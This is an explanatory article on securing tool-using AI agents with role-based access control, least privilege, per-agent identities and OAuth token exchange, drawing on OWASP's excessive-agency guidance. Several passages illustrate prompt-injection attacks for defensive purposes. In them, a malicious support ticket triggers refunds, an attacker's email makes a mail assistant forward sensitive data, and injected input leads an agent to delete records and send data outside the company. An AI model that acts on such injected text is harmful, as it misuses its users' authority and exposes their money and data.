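# Role-based access control for AI agents: narrow identities, inherited privileges and tool installation

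## Agents, tools and role-based access control

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions by calling tools. A tool is any function the agent can call to read, change or send something outside the model, such as a database query, an email or a refund. Role-based access control (RBAC) is a much older method of controlling who may do what in a computer system. Administrators attach permissions to named roles, such as billing clerk, and people or programs get them only through the roles they hold. *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) traces the idea to the multi-user systems of the 1970s. The timeline on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) page *Role-Based Access Control* starts with a formal model that David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn published in 1992. According to NIST, that model merged with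 the Sandhu framework in 2000, and the result became an American national standard in 2004.

Role-based access control becomes relevant to language models when they have tools. Text from a model can do harm when somebody acts on it, but a refund tool lets the model spend money directly. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share built to take actions.

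### The path of a tool call

Suppose a customer of an online shop asks its support agent where order 1182 is. The host program, the ordinary software that surrounds the model, sends the model the customer's message and a list of tools, with each tool's name, description and arguments. The model outputs a short piece of structured text naming one tool, say `get_order`, and one argument, 1182. This text does nothing by itself. The host reads it, attaches a credential (a key or token) and sends the request to the order service, which checks the credential and returns the record. The host adds the record to the conversation and runs the model again, and the model either writes an answer or names another tool.

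OpenAI's *Function calling* guide divides the exchange into much the same steps, with the code running "on the application side". Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model receives the tool's description and the result, but not the code that runs in between, so the credential need not enter the model's input. A careless developer can still expose the credential, for instance by pasting a key into the prompt or by giving the agent a command-line tool on a machine where keys are stored in files the tool can read.

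Some tools run outside the application. Anthropic runs a few, including web search and code execution, on its own servers. The application usually learns of such a call only after it has finished, so a check inside the application cannot stop it, and the developer can only choose whether to enable the tool. Other tools come from a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a program that offers tools to agents through a common protocol. In the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification, a user or a model initiates an action in the host, and a client component passes the request to the server, which adds another program to the request's path.

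Surapani and colleagues point out that the party that chooses the action, the user who asked for help, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be different. When a customer clicks a button in an ordinary web shop, the server can identify who clicked. With an agent, the order service receives a request from the host and has no access to the conversation that led to it.

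Before the service answers a request, it must settle two separate matters, authentication and authorization. Authentication is verifying the identity of whoever makes the request. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defines authorization as granting a principal access to certain information, where a principal is the entity to which a system grants permissions and attributes actions. A valid token may prove that a request came from the shop's support agent without establishing that the agent may issue refunds. The enforcement point is the component outside the model that permits or refuses the action. It can be in the host, in the target service or in a program between them.

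### Users, roles, permissions and sessions

Sandhu and colleagues' base model has four sets: users $U$, roles $R$, permissions $P$ and sessions $S$. They define a user as a human being "for simplicity", but note that the concept extends to "intelligent autonomous agents such as robots". A role is a job function that carries some authority. A permission is approval for a particular kind of access to one or more objects. A session is a period in which one user works with some of their roles active.

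Two relations tie these together, and administrators do most of their work by editing them:

$$UA \subseteq U \times R \qquad\qquad PA \subseteq P \times R$$

User assignment, $UA$, lists which users hold which roles. Permission assignment, $PA$, lists which permissions belong to which roles. Both are many-to-many: a user can hold several roles, and a permission can sit in several roles. No relation links a user straight to a permission. Each session $s$ belongs to a single user, $user(s)$, for its whole life, and its active roles must come from the roles that user holds:

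$$roles(s) \subseteq \{\, r \mid (user(s), r) \in UA \,\}$$

What the session may do is the union of the permissions of its active roles:

$$perms(s) = \bigcup_{r \in roles(s)} \{\, p \mid (p, r) \in PA \,\}$$

*Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) keeps this structure and builds permissions from pairs of an operation and an object, such as "read" and "order". Its `CheckAccess` function enforces them by taking a session, an operation and an object and determining whether the session has that permission. The check fails if none of the session's active roles grants it.

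A role differs from the user groups of most operating systems in how easily its permissions can be listed. On a Unix machine, an administrator can easily list a group's members but generally has to search the entire file system to find out what the group can access. Sandhu and colleagues propose that a role's permissions should be about as easy to list as its members. This is a useful test for anyone deploying an agent, because the first question after an incident is what the agent can do. Many well-accepted systems lacked a function for listing a role's permissions, so Ferraiolo and colleagues made it optional in their proposed standard.

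### A support agent with three roles

The shop's agent has its own account, `support-agent`, with three roles that carry eight permissions between them. When a customer enquires about a late parcel, the host opens a session and switches on only the two roles needed to handle the enquiry.

| Role | Permissions | Active in this session |
|---|---|---|
| order-viewer | read customer record, read order, read shipment | yes |
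| ticket-handler | read ticket, reply to ticket, close ticket | yes |
| refund-issuer | read payment, issue refund | no |

The session therefore has six permissions. When the model requests `get_order`, the enforcement point looks for the pair (read, order), finds it under order-viewer and allows the call. If the model then requests `issue_refund`, the enforcement point refuses because the session lacks the pair (issue, refund), even though the account holds the refund-issuer role. The host returns the refusal to the model as the tool's result, and the conversation continues. A request to delete the customer's record would fail in every session because none of the three roles includes that permission.

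The base RBAC model lets users choose which of their roles are active, a weakness that matters more for agents than for people. An employee can guard against slips by keeping a powerful role switched off until it is needed. But if a language model's own output can switch on the refund-issuer role, this safeguard is worth very little, because a misled model only has to make two calls instead of one. The host or a person should decide which roles a session gets.

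The permissions in the example are also coarse. Permission to read orders covers every customer's orders, and permission to issue refunds covers any amount. Attribute-based access control (ABAC) can set narrower conditions because it checks attributes of the requester, the object, the action and the circumstances for each request. An ABAC rule could let the agent read an order only if it belongs to the customer who opened the ticket, and refund it only if the amount is under $50. Doing this with roles alone would take a separate role for each customer or each limit. ABAC makes an agent's permissions harder to review, however, because no list shows them and a reviewer has to work out how the rules apply in each situation. A deployment can combine the two, using roles to set the maximum access and attributes to narrow it. Ordinary code can also narrow access. OpenAI advises developers who already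 know the order number to supply it in code and leave that argument out of the refund tool. OpenAI recommends this to reduce the model's work, but it also prevents the model from specifying another customer's order.

### Role hierarchies and separation of duties

Organizations rarely keep their roles in a flat list. In a role hierarchy a senior role includes the permissions of the roles junior to it, so a physician role includes everything that belongs to the health-care provider role and adds some permissions of its own. Mathematically the hierarchy is a partial order on roles, written $\geq$. A user may activate any role they hold or any role junior to it, and the session's permissions become

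$$perms(s) = \bigcup_{r \in roles(s)} \{\, p \mid \exists\, r'' \leq r,\ (p, r'') \in PA \,\}$$

Roles can inherit permissions through any number of levels. In an accounting example from Ferraiolo and colleagues, an administrator assigns John only the role of cashier supervisor, and John also receives the permissions of the cashier and general accounting roles. This saves administrators repetition, but a single assignment in $UA$ can grant far more than the role's name suggests, and a permission added to a junior role reaches the holders of every role above it. To prevent unwanted inheritance, Sandhu and colleagues describe a private role, from which no senior role inherits. Their example is test engineers who do not want a project supervisor to have access to unfinished work.

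Separation of duties, by contrast, forbids combinations of roles, so that no one person has enough authority to commit fraud alone. Ferraiolo and colleagues define two forms, each with a set of roles and a number $n$ of at least two. Under static separation, no user may hold $n$ or more roles from the set. A company might rule that the same employee cannot be both billing clerk and accounts receivable clerk, or that nobody may hold three of the four roles involved in purchasing. The rule has to count inherited roles, because otherwise a user could get both clerk roles through a supervisor role that inherits them. Under dynamic separation, a user may hold the conflicting roles but may not activate $n$ or more of them in one session. A cashier who is also a cashier supervisor has to drop the cashier role, and so close the cash drawer, before approving corrections to the drawer.

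Both forms assume that each individual has only one user identifier. Sandhu and colleagues warn that the controls break down if someone has two. This mistake is easy to make with software. A company could give one agent program two accounts, one to request refunds and one to approve them, and satisfy the formula even though the same model, reading the same ticket, makes both decisions.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

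RBAC provides a way to restrict an agent but doesn't determine how tight the restrictions should be. The usual answer is least privilege, one of eight design principles for protecting information that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975. Under this principle, every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges needed to complete the job. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine when somebody has misused a privilege.

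Sandhu and colleagues note that RBAC "cannot enforce application of" principles such as least privilege, since a security officer can put any permissions into any role. Agents add a further difficulty because their tasks keep changing. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a browser agent that a developer tells to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and should have no access to anything else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. If the developer then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs a different set of permissions. A phone app's developer can list its permissions in advance, but an agent's task exists only once the user has typed it. A role fixed at deployment therefore has to cover every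 task the owner expects, and it will be too broad for nearly all of them.

Complete mediation requires a system to check that every access to every object is authorized. Saltzer and Schroeder add that this requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and that designers should be skeptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed. Surapani and colleagues argue that agent systems should apply complete mediation at the tool call. The alternative is to give the agent a broad credential at startup and trust every call it makes afterward.

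Assigning tools to roles works better when the tools' names describe what they do. A browser agent's tools may be only clicks and keystrokes, which are too general to serve as permissions for a role. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system called ceLLMate that instead checks the HTTP messages the browser sends to websites, where posting a comment looks different from deleting a project.

Even if every request is checked correctly, each is checked on its own. The support agent is allowed to read customer records and reply to tickets, so it can send one customer's address to another. Sandhu and colleagues treated control over sequences of operations as outside RBAC, to be built on top of it.

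### The confused deputy and prompt injection

An agent can hold exactly the permissions it should and still use them for the wrong person. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells "a nearly true story" of this from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write files there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing information.

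Nobody had broken an access rule. The compiler ran with authority from both the user who invoked it and the license the operators had given it, and it could not specify which to use for a given file. Hardy observes that the code was correct when written and became wrong when somebody added the license. The engineers first tried a system call for switching between the two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that both name an object and authorize its use. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user without one for the billing file could not have made the compiler write to it.

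Like the compiler, an agent can be tricked into misusing its authority, but for an agent ordinary prose can be enough. Prompt injection is text that an attacker places in material the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a support ticket, so that the model treats it as an instruction. Surapani and colleagues class it as a type of confused deputy, in which the agent acts on untrusted content with the user's authority. If injected text in a ticket causes the support agent's model to output a refund request while refund-issuer is active, the credential is genuine, the role is correct and `CheckAccess` approves the request.

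Training the model to ignore instructions in outside text helps, but it cannot replace an enforcement point. Christodorescu and colleagues note that an attacker can look for the 1% of cases in which a guard that refuses correctly 99% of the time fails, and that nobody can prove a language model will always apply a policy. Developers also cannot simply switch off the tendency to follow instructions encountered during a task, since much of an agent's usefulness depends on it. For example, an agent summarizing one issue may learn from the page that it depends on another, and should then read both. Tool descriptions are also outside text that changes what the model does. The paper distinguishes useful adjustment from attack by where the instruction came from and how far it changes the task, but current agents have no dependable record of where an instruction came from.

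Roles limit what an attack can do even before any of this is resolved. In the session about the late parcel, the host has switched off the refund-issuer role, so the same malicious ticket cannot get money from the shop. It could still get the agent to close the ticket or put another customer's details in the reply.

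## Excessive agency and where access control meets it

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, calls this kind of exposure excessive agency. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions in response to "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs" from a language model, whatever made the model malfunction. An attacker may have planted instructions in an email, a compromised agent may have passed on bad ones, or the model may have made something up. A bad output does damage only when software acts on it, so a developer can reduce excessive agency without making the model more reliable.

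### Functionality, permissions and autonomy

OWASP traces the problem to three root causes, which often occur together. One is excessive functionality, which means the agent's tools can do more than the job requires. A developer who wants an agent to read documents may pick a third-party tool that can also modify and delete them. A tool the team tried during development and then dropped may still be available to the agent. A tool meant to run one shell command may fail to block others.

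Excessive permissions arise in the system that the tool contacts. OWASP gives the example of a tool that only needs to read from a database but logs in with an identity that can also insert, update and delete records. Another example is a tool that should fetch the current user's files but connects through a privileged account with access to everyone's.

Excessive autonomy means that an application takes a high-impact action without an independent check, such as deleting a user's documents without asking the user to confirm.

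Functionality and permissions are easy to confuse because both describe what an agent can do. A product-lookup tool might contain only code for reading, while its database account can also delete. The extra permission has no effect unless the tool sends a query its developer did not intend, which can happen if the model writes part of the query. Alternatively, the tool might have a delete function but a read-only account. The model can call the function, but the database will reject the query. This second mistake is safer, but only until somebody gives the account delete permission for an unrelated reason, much as Hardy's compiler became dangerous when the operators gave it a new license.

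OWASP recommends narrowing both. An agent that recommends products might need only read access to a single products table, and the database should enforce that limit on the identity the tool uses. OWASP also advises developers to put authorization in the target systems rather than rely on the model to decide whether an action is allowed, which is the principle of complete mediation.

### The mailbox assistant

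OWASP illustrates all three causes with one example. A personal assistant has access to someone's mailbox to summarize incoming messages. It only needs to read messages, but the plug-in the developer chose can also send them. An attacker's email tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker.

OWASP gives three remedies, any of which would prevent the theft:

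- The developer can remove the excess functionality by using a mail tool that can only read. When the model asks to send a message, the host has no code to run.
- The developer can remove the excess permission by connecting with a read-only scope through OAuth, a standard way for a user to give a program a limited token instead of a password. The host may run the sending code, but the mail service refuses.
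- The developer can remove the excess autonomy by making the user review every draft and press "send". The message exists, but it goes nowhere until a person acts.

OWASP adds that a limit on how many messages the assistant can send would reduce the damage without preventing it.

These remedies fail in different ways. A read-only tool no longer protects anyone if a colleague later installs a second mail plug-in that can send, whereas a read-only token still limits every tool that uses it. Neither helps if the assistant has another way to pass on what it reads, such as a tool that fetches any web address. OWASP advises against such open-ended tools where a narrower one would do. The review step works only if the user notices that something is wrong with the draft. The malicious email can still distort the summary under any of the three remedies, because the assistant has to read the mail to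 summarize it.

The example is also convenient because the assistant doesn't need to send anything. If its owner wants it to answer routine mail, it needs a sending function and a token that permits sending. Neither is then excessive, so two of OWASP's three remedies, the read-only tool and the read-only token, are ruled out and only the review remains.

### From sixth place to third

OWASP includes excessive agency in its Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of the main security risks in software built on large language models (LLMs). Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from a company that sells tools for testing agents, reports that it rose from eighth place in 2023 to sixth in the 2025 edition and third in the 2026 edition. In the 2026 edition, which OWASP (2026) published on August 3, only prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information rank higher.

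Earlier editions relied entirely on a vote among practitioners. For 2026 the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, according to an article by the software security company ReversingLabs that draws on an interview with project co-chair Steve Wilson. Of these records, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail for classifiers to sort. The vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. The project leaders kept the vote dominant so that a single noisy year of data could not override the judgment of hundreds of practitioners. The incidents can still move an entry by a tier when they differ widely from the vote.

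The vote strongly affected the ranking. Prompt injection came first, although on incident numbers alone it would have missed the top ten. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." That is plausible, but the count would also be low if databases filed these attacks under their consequences, such as leaked data or a deleted file. Voters ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it was near the top by incident numbers, and it finished seventh.

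Both the expert vote and the incident record supported excessive agency's rise in the OWASP ranking. In the September announcement from OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls it the risk on which expert judgment and the record "agree most clearly". It may not be the best-supported entry, though, because Respan reports that OWASP is most confident in its placing of sensitive information disclosure.

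The ranking is reasonable evidence that excessive agency deserves early attention. It is little help in estimating how likely any particular agent is to cause harm, because the incident records don't include the number of agents running without incident. Companies deployed many more agents between the two editions, so incidents could have multiplied even if each agent had become safer. An entry can also rise in the ranking because others fall. Security teams can't use a single rank for excessive agency to decide whether to focus on functionality, permissions or autonomy.

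*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) categorizes the defenses that practitioners proposed for the agent system OpenClaw. Least-privilege access control was the most common, at 27% of suggestions, compared with 12% for checking the source of skills (installable packages of instructions, often with scripts) and plug-ins, and 10% for human oversight and approval. These figures measure how often practitioners suggested each defense, which may not match how well it works.

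### Tool misuse, privilege abuse and the supply chain

In December 2025, OWASP (2025) published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with contributions from more than 100 experts. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, explains that the project had already covered excessive agency but wanted to cover agent security in more depth. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the older LLM list now covers the model as a component of an application, and the agentic list covers it as an actor with tools and memory. Many deployments fit both descriptions, and OWASP recommends reading the two lists together. Three of the agentic entries directly concern access control.

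Tool misuse and exploitation (ASI02) is harm that an agent does with legitimate tools. In *Agentic Security*, the list's co-lead, Sotiropoulos (2026), gives the example of a tool that accepts plain-language requests such as "clean old items and provide a summary". An attacker's input leads the agent to treat valid records as old and delete them. The agent then emails the summary and the affected data outside the company with a tool it is allowed to use. Sotiropoulos describes such sequences as remaining "in policy" because the agent has permission for every step.

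In identity and privilege abuse (ASI03), an agent has authority it should not have. In Sotiropoulos's example, a coding assistant holds a powerful GitHub token. During a handoff, the token leaks to a coordinating agent that should have had fewer privileges, and an attacker uses a request to that agent to make a private project public. Delegation, in which one principal passes some of its authority to another, can spread authority in this way without an administrator assigning a role.

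The agentic supply chain entry (ASI04) concerns components that the agent loads from elsewhere, including tools, prompts and MCP servers, which someone may have poisoned or impersonated. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* includes a malicious extension among the possible triggers, but its three root causes concern how much a tool can do, not who made it. OWASP's 2023 list covered both in one entry, insecure plug-in design. Respan notes that OWASP later split that entry, putting what a tool may do under excessive agency and where it came from under supply chain. Marketplaces for skills make a tool's origin a more pressing concern, since an agent's owner can install a stranger's work in moments.

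The boundaries between the three are loose. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), for instance, includes delegation in two of them, summarizing ASI02 as misuse through "unsafe delegation and parameter injection" and ASI03 as abuse in delegation chains. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalog of agent failures, has more usable rules. An incident is tool misuse if the agent used a legitimate tool unsafely "while remaining within its granted privileges". It is privilege abuse if someone abused credentials, delegation or inherited privileges, and a supply chain incident if a component was hostile, compromised or tampered with. The registry lets one incident carry several codes, and all 451 of its records within the list's scope have at least one code.

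Even these rules leave hard cases. Sotiropoulos illustrates the supply chain entry with a GitHub tool that returns text suggesting further actions, which the agent carries out with its own authorized credentials. If the tool is genuine and only the text passing through it is malicious, this would count as tool misuse under the registry's rule. The phrase "granted privileges" is also hard to apply to an agent that runs under a developer's own account. GitHub accepts everything such an agent does, but nobody decided that the agent should be able to delete projects. To tell misuse of granted privileges from abuse of inherited ones, an investigator needs a record of which privileges the agent was supposed to have, and that record exists when the agent has its own identity and assigned roles.

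### Where roles stop

RBAC works well against excessive permissions because an administrator can list the operations the agent needs and include only those in its roles. It can also prevent much excessive functionality, because a host can offer the model only the tools that match the session's active roles. The shop's agent, for example, would not see `issue_refund` while it handles a late parcel. Roles can also restrict who may install a tool, but they cannot establish that the tool behaves as described. That takes measures such as signatures and a check that the code has not changed since someone reviewed it.

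Some agents have no role separate from their user's. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) observes that coding agents commonly inherit the logged-in user's permissive credentials, and it addresses ASI03 with a sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections a program can reach. Like RBAC, a sandbox enforces its limits outside the model.

Excessive autonomy is different because an agent can do harm, even without an attacker, while using only the permissions its task requires. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a parcel that did arrive, and the support agent's model misreads the shipment record and agrees. The host has rightly activated the refund-issuer role, since handling refunds is the agent's task in this session. The enforcement point approves the refund because `CheckAccess` takes a session, an operation and an object, none of which shows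 whether the parcel arrived. Tightening the role wouldn't help, because the agent must be able to issue refunds to do its job.

Roles can help here. In the spirit of separation of duties, the shop could let the agent draft refunds but reserve permission to issue them for a human role. This turns part of the autonomy problem into a permissions problem, though a person must then spend time on every refund. RBAC can guarantee that someone with the right role approved the payment, but it can't identify the few drafts that deserve a careful look or make the approver read them. The agentic list has a separate entry, ASI09, for people who trust an agent's output too much and approve something harmful.

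Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, objects to this whole approach, telling ReversingLabs that an agent's behavior is new each time it runs, so nobody can approve it in advance, and that limiting an agent's agency also limits its ability to find and repair its own security gaps. Maccherone would focus on detecting failures quickly and letting the system adapt. In the same article, Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login and authorization software, argues that permissions can be deterministic even though the model is not, and that limiting an agent to one record turns "a breach into a log entry".

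Hayes's argument is stronger on permissions. An administrator doesn't have to predict what an agent will do to deny it access to a table it never needs, and fast feedback comes too late once a customer's address has left the company. Maccherone's point is stronger on autonomy, where the action is part of the agent's job and more gates mean more interruptions. Narrow roles at least reduce the number of actions that need a gate.

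The table sets OWASP's causes against the controls that reduce them, with the closest agentic entry for each.

| Cause | Example | Main control | What can still go wrong | Closest agentic entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality: unneeded tool | a plug-in left over from testing | Installation: an allowlist of approved tools, and removal of the rest | an approved tool turns out to be malicious | ASI02, ASI04 |
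| Functionality: unneeded function in a useful tool | a mail reader that can also send | Installation and role: a narrower tool, or a role without that function | another tool offers the same function | ASI02 |
| Permissions: credential too broad | a lookup tool that can delete records | Role: read-only access to the one table it needs | the agent discloses data it may read | ASI03 |
| Permissions: shared privileged account | a file tool that can open every user's documents | Identity: a separate account for the agent, and access limited to the current user's files | the agent misuses that user's own files | ASI03 |
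| Autonomy: no check on a high-impact action | documents deleted without confirmation | Approval: a person confirms the action before it runs | the person approves a mistake | ASI02, ASI09 |

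## Giving each agent its own identity

An administrator can assign roles to an agent only if the agent has its own account. Many agents have none and sign in with a credential that belongs to a person or to other software. Microsoft's advice on least privilege for agents describes teams that cannot say clearly whether an agent acts under its own identity, a user's delegated authority or a mix of the two. The choice determines whose permissions apply and how much an investigator can learn from the logs.

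### Four ways to sign in

Suppose the shop also lets its employees use the support agent. Leo, who packs parcels in the warehouse, asks when parcel 1182 left the building, and the agent has to query the shipping service.

The agent could use Leo's session by sending the token from his login. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, calls this impersonation, because a service that receives the token cannot distinguish the agent from the user. An impersonation token can be short-lived or limited to some of Leo's permissions, but the log will show Leo's name either way. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* warns against letting an agent assume a user's role, because the agent then has all of that user's permissions for the whole session.

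A shared service account is a non-human account that several programs use, often with the same key. Its permissions have to cover what every program needs, so each program can do more than its job requires. AWS notes that a leaked key exposes every agent that uses it until administrators replace it in all of them.

If the agent acts under its own identity, administrators can assign roles to it directly. WSO2's *Access control for agents* describes an identity product in which an administrator opens a role and adds agents to it. This suits work that no user requested, such as a nightly search for stuck parcels. It works less well for Leo's question, because the shipping service receives no information about Leo, and anyone who can talk to the agent can reach whatever the agent can reach.

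On-behalf-of access keeps the agent's own identity and adds the user's name. The shipping service can then refuse a request that Leo could not have made without the agent.

| Arrangement | Identity the service receives | Permissions that apply | What the log records | What revocation cuts off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed session | Leo | Leo's, or the part of them that the token carries | Leo, whoever acted | Leo's own session as well as the agent's |
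| Shared service account | the shared account | everything that any program on the account needs | the account, but neither the program nor the user | every program on the account |
| Own identity | `support-agent` | those of the agent's roles | the agent, but not who asked | this agent, for all users |
| Own identity on behalf of a user | `support-agent`, acting for Leo | those that Leo, the agent and the task have in common | the agent and Leo | the agent for everyone, or only its access for Leo |

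AWS ranks these arrangements in a similar order. Its five-level maturity scale puts shared keys at level one, a dedicated role for each agent at level two, and signed statements about the user at level four.

### Token exchange, step by step

On-behalf-of access needs a credential that names two principals. OAuth can supply one through token exchange, which Jones and colleagues specify in RFC 8693. An authorization server, the system that issues tokens, takes one or two existing tokens and returns a new one for a particular service. Such a token typically contains claims, statements such as who the user is and when the token expires. The server signs the claims so that any alteration can be detected.

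For Leo's question, the exchange could run as follows:

1. Leo signs in, and the authorization server issues a token whose subject claim, `sub`, names Leo. The token may also contain a `may_act` claim, which names the support agent as a party allowed to act for Leo.
2. The host authenticates with the agent's own credential and requests an exchange. It sends Leo's token as the `subject_token` and the agent's as the `actor_token`, and it specifies the shipping service and the scope it wants.
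3. The authorization server validates both tokens and checks whether this agent may act for Leo, using the `may_act` claim or its own policy.
4. The authorization server issues a new token for the shipping service.
5. The host attaches the new token to the tool call. The shipping service checks that the token is genuine, unexpired and intended for it, and then decides whether to allow the request.

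The main claims in the new token would look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "aud": "https://shipping.shop.example",
  "sub": "leo@shop.example",
  "scope": "shipment.read",
  "exp": 1796601600,
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
}
```

The issuer (`iss`) is the authorization server, the audience (`aud`) is the only service that should accept the token, and `exp` is the expiry time. Leo remains the subject, and the actor claim (`act`) identifies the agent. If the agent passes work to another agent, the new `act` claim can contain the earlier one as a history, but the service must base its access decision only on the current actor and the token's top-level claims.

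The `actor_token` is optional, but if a developer omits it, the exchange can produce only an impersonation token, which names Leo alone. The tool calls would still succeed in testing, so the mistake might go unnoticed until somebody reads the logs. The host should also authenticate itself during the exchange. Jones and colleagues warn that otherwise anyone holding a stolen token could exchange it for other tokens.

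A single token request can also cover more access than the developer intended. If the host requests "read" and "refund" for the shipping and payment services, it is asking for both scopes at both services, even if the task only needs to read shipments and issue refunds. Requesting a separate token for each service, with only the scope needed there, avoids the extra access.

Some deployments don't identify the agent in an `act` claim. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes a more common OAuth process in which the user approves access in a browser and the agent then collects the token with its own credential. The token identifies the agent in the `client_id` claim and the user in `sub`. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing specifications do not define one consistent way to represent a delegated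 actor. A service that checks only `act` could therefore mistake an agent's request for the user's own.

### Effective permission is an intersection

Naming both principals is useful only if the service takes both into account. An agent acting for a user should be able to do only what the user may do, what the agent's role allows and what the task requires. If $P_u$ is the set of the user's permissions, $P_a$ the set from the agent's active roles and $P_t$ the set within the task's scope, the effective permissions are

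$$P_{\text{effective}} = P_u \cap P_a \cap P_t$$

With the sets cut down to a few permissions each, Leo's request gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
P_u &= \{\text{read order},\ \text{read shipment},\ \text{change stock}\}\\
P_a &= \{\text{read order},\ \text{read shipment},\ \text{issue refund}\}\\
P_t &= \{\text{read shipment}\}
\end{aligned}
$$

Only "read shipment" is in all three. The agent cannot issue a refund because Leo isn't allowed to, it cannot change stock because its role does not include that, and it cannot read the order because answering the question doesn't require it.

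Now suppose the service allows a request if either Leo or the agent has permission. The combined set is

$$P_u \cup P_a = \{\text{read order},\ \text{read shipment},\ \text{change stock},\ \text{issue refund}\}$$

Leo can now ask the agent to refund a friend's order, and the payment goes through on the agent's authority. This is Hardy's confused deputy again, because either party's authority is enough to allow the action. The union also lets the agent act on Leo's authority, so malicious text in a delivery note could make the agent change stock levels, although no administrator gave it that permission.

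Developers are unlikely to choose a union deliberately, but one can arise when a host holds both Leo's token and the agent's, and retries a refused request with the other token. An agent that answers users entirely under its own identity has a related flaw. The service checks $P_a$ and ignores $P_u$, so Leo's friend would still get the refund.

Each deployment has to write its own policy for calculating the intersection of the agent's and the user's permissions, because OAuth does not calculate it. Kasselman and colleagues require services to use both the agent's and the user's identifiers when they decide on access. The authorization server can leave out excess scopes when it issues the token, and the target service can check the rest when the request arrives. The calculation has to compare permissions rather than role names, because Leo's packer role and the agent's order-viewer role share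 two permissions. It also has to compare the objects those permissions cover. If Leo may see shipments from one warehouse and the agent may see them all, the result should cover only shipments from Leo's warehouse.

The rule can block legitimate work. Customers can't issue refunds, so an agent limited to a customer's permissions can't either. The shop could let customers request refunds on their own orders and have a separate payment program, with its own identity, decide on each request. If the agent instead issues refunds under its own identity, customers are directing a principal with more authority than they have, so the shop needs conditions on each refund, such as the customer match and the $50 limit in the earlier example.

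### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

Agents reach many tools through MCP servers, and the protocol's latest specification, dated July 28, 2026, sets rules for tokens. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) treats the server as an OAuth service and the client as a program acting for a resource owner, often the user. Support for authorization is optional. The OAuth rules apply to servers that communicate over HTTP, while a server running as a local program should get its credentials from its environment. On an employee's laptop, those credentials may well belong to the employee, in which case the agent acts under the employee's identity.

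For HTTP connections, the client must specify which server a token is for. The server must reject tokens issued for any other audience and must not pass the client's token on to another service. A tool that needs to call the payment service therefore has to get a separate token, and Kasselman and colleagues suggest using token exchange to do this. According to the Model Context Protocol specification, the audience rule is only fully effective if the authorization server supports it.

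A client may use several authorization servers run by different organizations. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that a typical deployment involves more parties than a user and an application. Before sending a user to sign in, the client must record which authorization server should respond. If the response names a different issuer, the client must stop before sending the code it would exchange for a token.

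Under the specification, clients should request only the scopes they need, but two of its rules can work against this. First, if a server doesn't specify which scopes a request needs, the client asks for every scope on the server's published list. That list should contain only the minimum for basic use, but a developer who publishes all the scopes gives every new client a broad token. Second, a client that needs an extra scope partway through its work should request it along with all the scopes it has already requested, so that it doesn't lose access it still needs.

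This union enlarges $P_t$, although it doesn't add a second principal's authority as the union of Leo's and the agent's permissions does. An agent that reads files all morning and edits one at noon can still edit files in the afternoon. Starting each task with a new token and discarding the old one would prevent scopes from accumulating across tasks.

MCP authorization also does not ensure that each agent has its own identity. Every client needs a client ID, and the preferred kind is a web address where the developer publishes a description of the client. Many installations of the same application can share that address, in which case the ID identifies the software but not which company's agent, or which of a company's several agents, made the request.

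### Standards still in progress

RFC 8693 is a published standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), but standards specifically for agents are still drafts. One draft, by Kasselman and colleagues at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, combines existing standards instead of defining a new protocol. A working group has adopted this draft and replaced it with a successor, according to the IETF's *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* status page. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes another combination of OAuth extensions, which adds evidence that the user consented.

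Kasselman and colleagues use two specifications from the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards based on OAuth. The Shared Signals Framework lets systems notify one another when a session ends or a risk level changes. The backchannel authentication protocol can send an approval request to the user's phone. Kasselman and colleagues argue that a user's click in the agent's own interface does not authorize an action unless the authorization server issues a grant that reflects it.

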